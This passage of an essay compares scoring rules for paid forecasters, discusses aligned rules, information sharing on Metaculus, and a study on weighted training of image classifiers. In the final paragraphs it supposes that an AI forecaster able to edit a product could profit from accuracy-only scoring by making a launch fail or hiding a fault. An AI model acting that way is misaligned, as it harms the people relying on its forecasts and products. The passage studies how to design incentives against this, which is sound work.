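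Suppose the board asks two forecasters what will happen with full tests and without them. If the forecasts cover only the launch date, the board learns that the chance of being on time is 0.5 with the tests and 1 without. It skips the tests and ends up with the broken product, even though both forecasts were honest. If the forecasts also cover faults, the board can see the danger and keep the tests without deciding how many days of delay a fault is worth. Joint scoring removes the need to put numbers on preferences, but the company still has to ask about everything that matters to it.

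The advantage is real when a decision involves values that people find hard to express as numbers but easy to recognize in a concrete choice. Because the board sees the forecasts before it acts, it can also reject a plan for a reason it hadn't anticipated. If payment were based on results, the board would discover that reason only after the damage, and the discovery would affect only what the company paid.

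Oesterheld doubts that forecasts are easier to judge than results. If ten yes-or-no features matter, a full forecast contains 1,023 separate probabilities, while the result is ten answers. A board would need a summary of the forecast, and whoever writes the summary decides what the board notices. People also make systematic errors about risk, which a persuasive forecaster could exploit. On this view, a board can judge one finished launch more reliably than it can compare two forecasts that each cover many possible results.

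The two methods can also be combined. Oesterheld points out that the company could ask one expert for full forecasts of every action, choose an action itself, and pay her according to how it values the result. If the expert doesn't know the company's preferences, she has a reason to be honest about every action, since the company might choose any of them. But this secrecy suits an expert who can only advise. An engineer who doesn't know whether the company would prefer a late launch or a broken one can't use her payment to decide which harm to avoid.

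The preferences may return in another form if nobody looks at the forecasts. Hudson suggests using the forecasts to train an AI system that proposes actions. A reward model, a program that scores results in place of a person, would evaluate the predicted outcome of each proposal. The preferences would then be in the reward model rather than in the forecasters' scores. The AI system would learn to propose actions whose forecasts the reward model scores highly, so leaving a preference out of the reward model would do the same damage as leaving it out of an aligned rule.

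Leaving preferences out also lets a forecaster profit from secret harm, as in both $100 gains in the earlier table. The argument for leaving them out is therefore strong when the forecaster is a system that can only answer questions, but weak when the forecaster is an engineer with access to the product.

A purely competitive score also fails to reward information sharing, which the company values. Sempere and Lawsen observe that a contest for relative accuracy discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had commented on 21 per cent or fewer of the questions they forecast. One forecaster in the top ten reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. This evidence is only suggestive, because it doesn't show how much the same people would have shared without competition.

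Sempere and Lawsen propose adding a reward for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast. That would give an engineer a reason to tell her colleagues about a faulty part. But Hudson's uniqueness theorem implies that a company using a symmetric rule can't add such a reward without losing the protection of joint scoring, because the group would again earn more from predictable outcomes.

### Training a learner on the preferences

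There is also evidence from *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) that putting human values into a score can weaken the incentive to learn. Missing pneumonia on a chest X-ray is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often train image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories, with a heavier penalty for missed cases. The study compared this practice with the simpler one of training the program without the extra penalty and adjusting its probabilities for the human's priorities afterwards.

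The researchers gave one category 99 times the weight of any other. They used a deep neural network for chest X-rays and a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, for CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled images. They trained each version five times and scored both methods with the same weighted penalty on images not used in training. In the table, a lower penalty is better. The last column shows how much the later adjustment improved the value of the final classifications to the human.

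| Category with the extra weight | Penalty after weighted training | Penalty after later adjustment | Reduction in penalty | Gain in value of classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats (10 categories) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
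| Maple trees (100 categories) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Training without the weights gave a lower average penalty in every case, even though the penalty included the weights. In every case except lung infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs beat the best weighted run. The gains in the final classifications were smaller, and in two cases there were none.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating learning how likely each category is from choosing what to report. With a weight of 99 to 1, a program that estimates a 0.5 chance of pneumonia does best to report 0.99. If it learns that the chance is really 0.9, its best report rises only to 0.999, so learning this hardly affects its penalty.

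With two equally common categories, a logarithmic penalty and no weights, a program that starts at even odds and learns the answer for certain lowers its expected penalty by 0.69. With 99-to-1 weights that average 1, the same discovery lowers it by only 0.06. This is because the program can remove most of its initial penalty by exaggerating the probability of the more heavily weighted category, without learning anything about the image.

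When nobody adjusted the results afterwards, programs trained without the weights did worse on the weighted penalty than programs trained with them. The experiment therefore supports applying human priorities at a later stage, but gives no reason to ignore them.

Only part of this finding carries over to aligned scoring rules. Autor and colleagues' weights multiply the penalty, which changes the best report and weakens the incentive to learn. An aligned scoring rule instead adds a bonus for a launch that doesn't depend on the report, so for a question with two outcomes, the company can include its preferences without weakening that incentive.

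With three outcomes and an all-powerful forecaster, something similar to the classifier problem does appear. Suppose a cancellation is worth 0, a late launch 0.99 and an on-time launch 1. An engineer is sure that the launch will be either late or on time, considers the two equally likely, and could do research to find out which it will be. Doing so would raise her expected payment by $200 under the three-outcome Brier rule, but by one cent under the aligned rule. Such a small reward is reasonable if the company cares that little whether the launch is late, but not if the same research would also have revealed a risk of cancellation that she had overlooked.

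The study's remedy is harder to apply to paid forecasters. Training for accuracy first and applying values later is safe for an X-ray program because its prediction doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia. But an engineer paid only for accuracy can profit by making the launch fail, however the company later uses her forecast. Autor and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out interactive and sequential settings, which include the cases for which Shi and colleagues designed aligned rules. The tests used a single, extreme ratio of weights, apart from one variant based on how rare each condition was. People also don't learn the way neural networks do.

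For an AI forecaster, the better choice depends on what the system can do besides forecast. If it can only return probabilities, and its forecasts don't affect the outcome, developers can follow Autor and colleagues and keep the values out of training. A bonus for good outcomes wouldn't change what such a system does, because its reports couldn't affect whether it got the bonus. If the system can also edit the product, the bonus gives it a reason not to make the launch fail. The developers would still have to decide whether a launch with a hidden fault earns the bonus.
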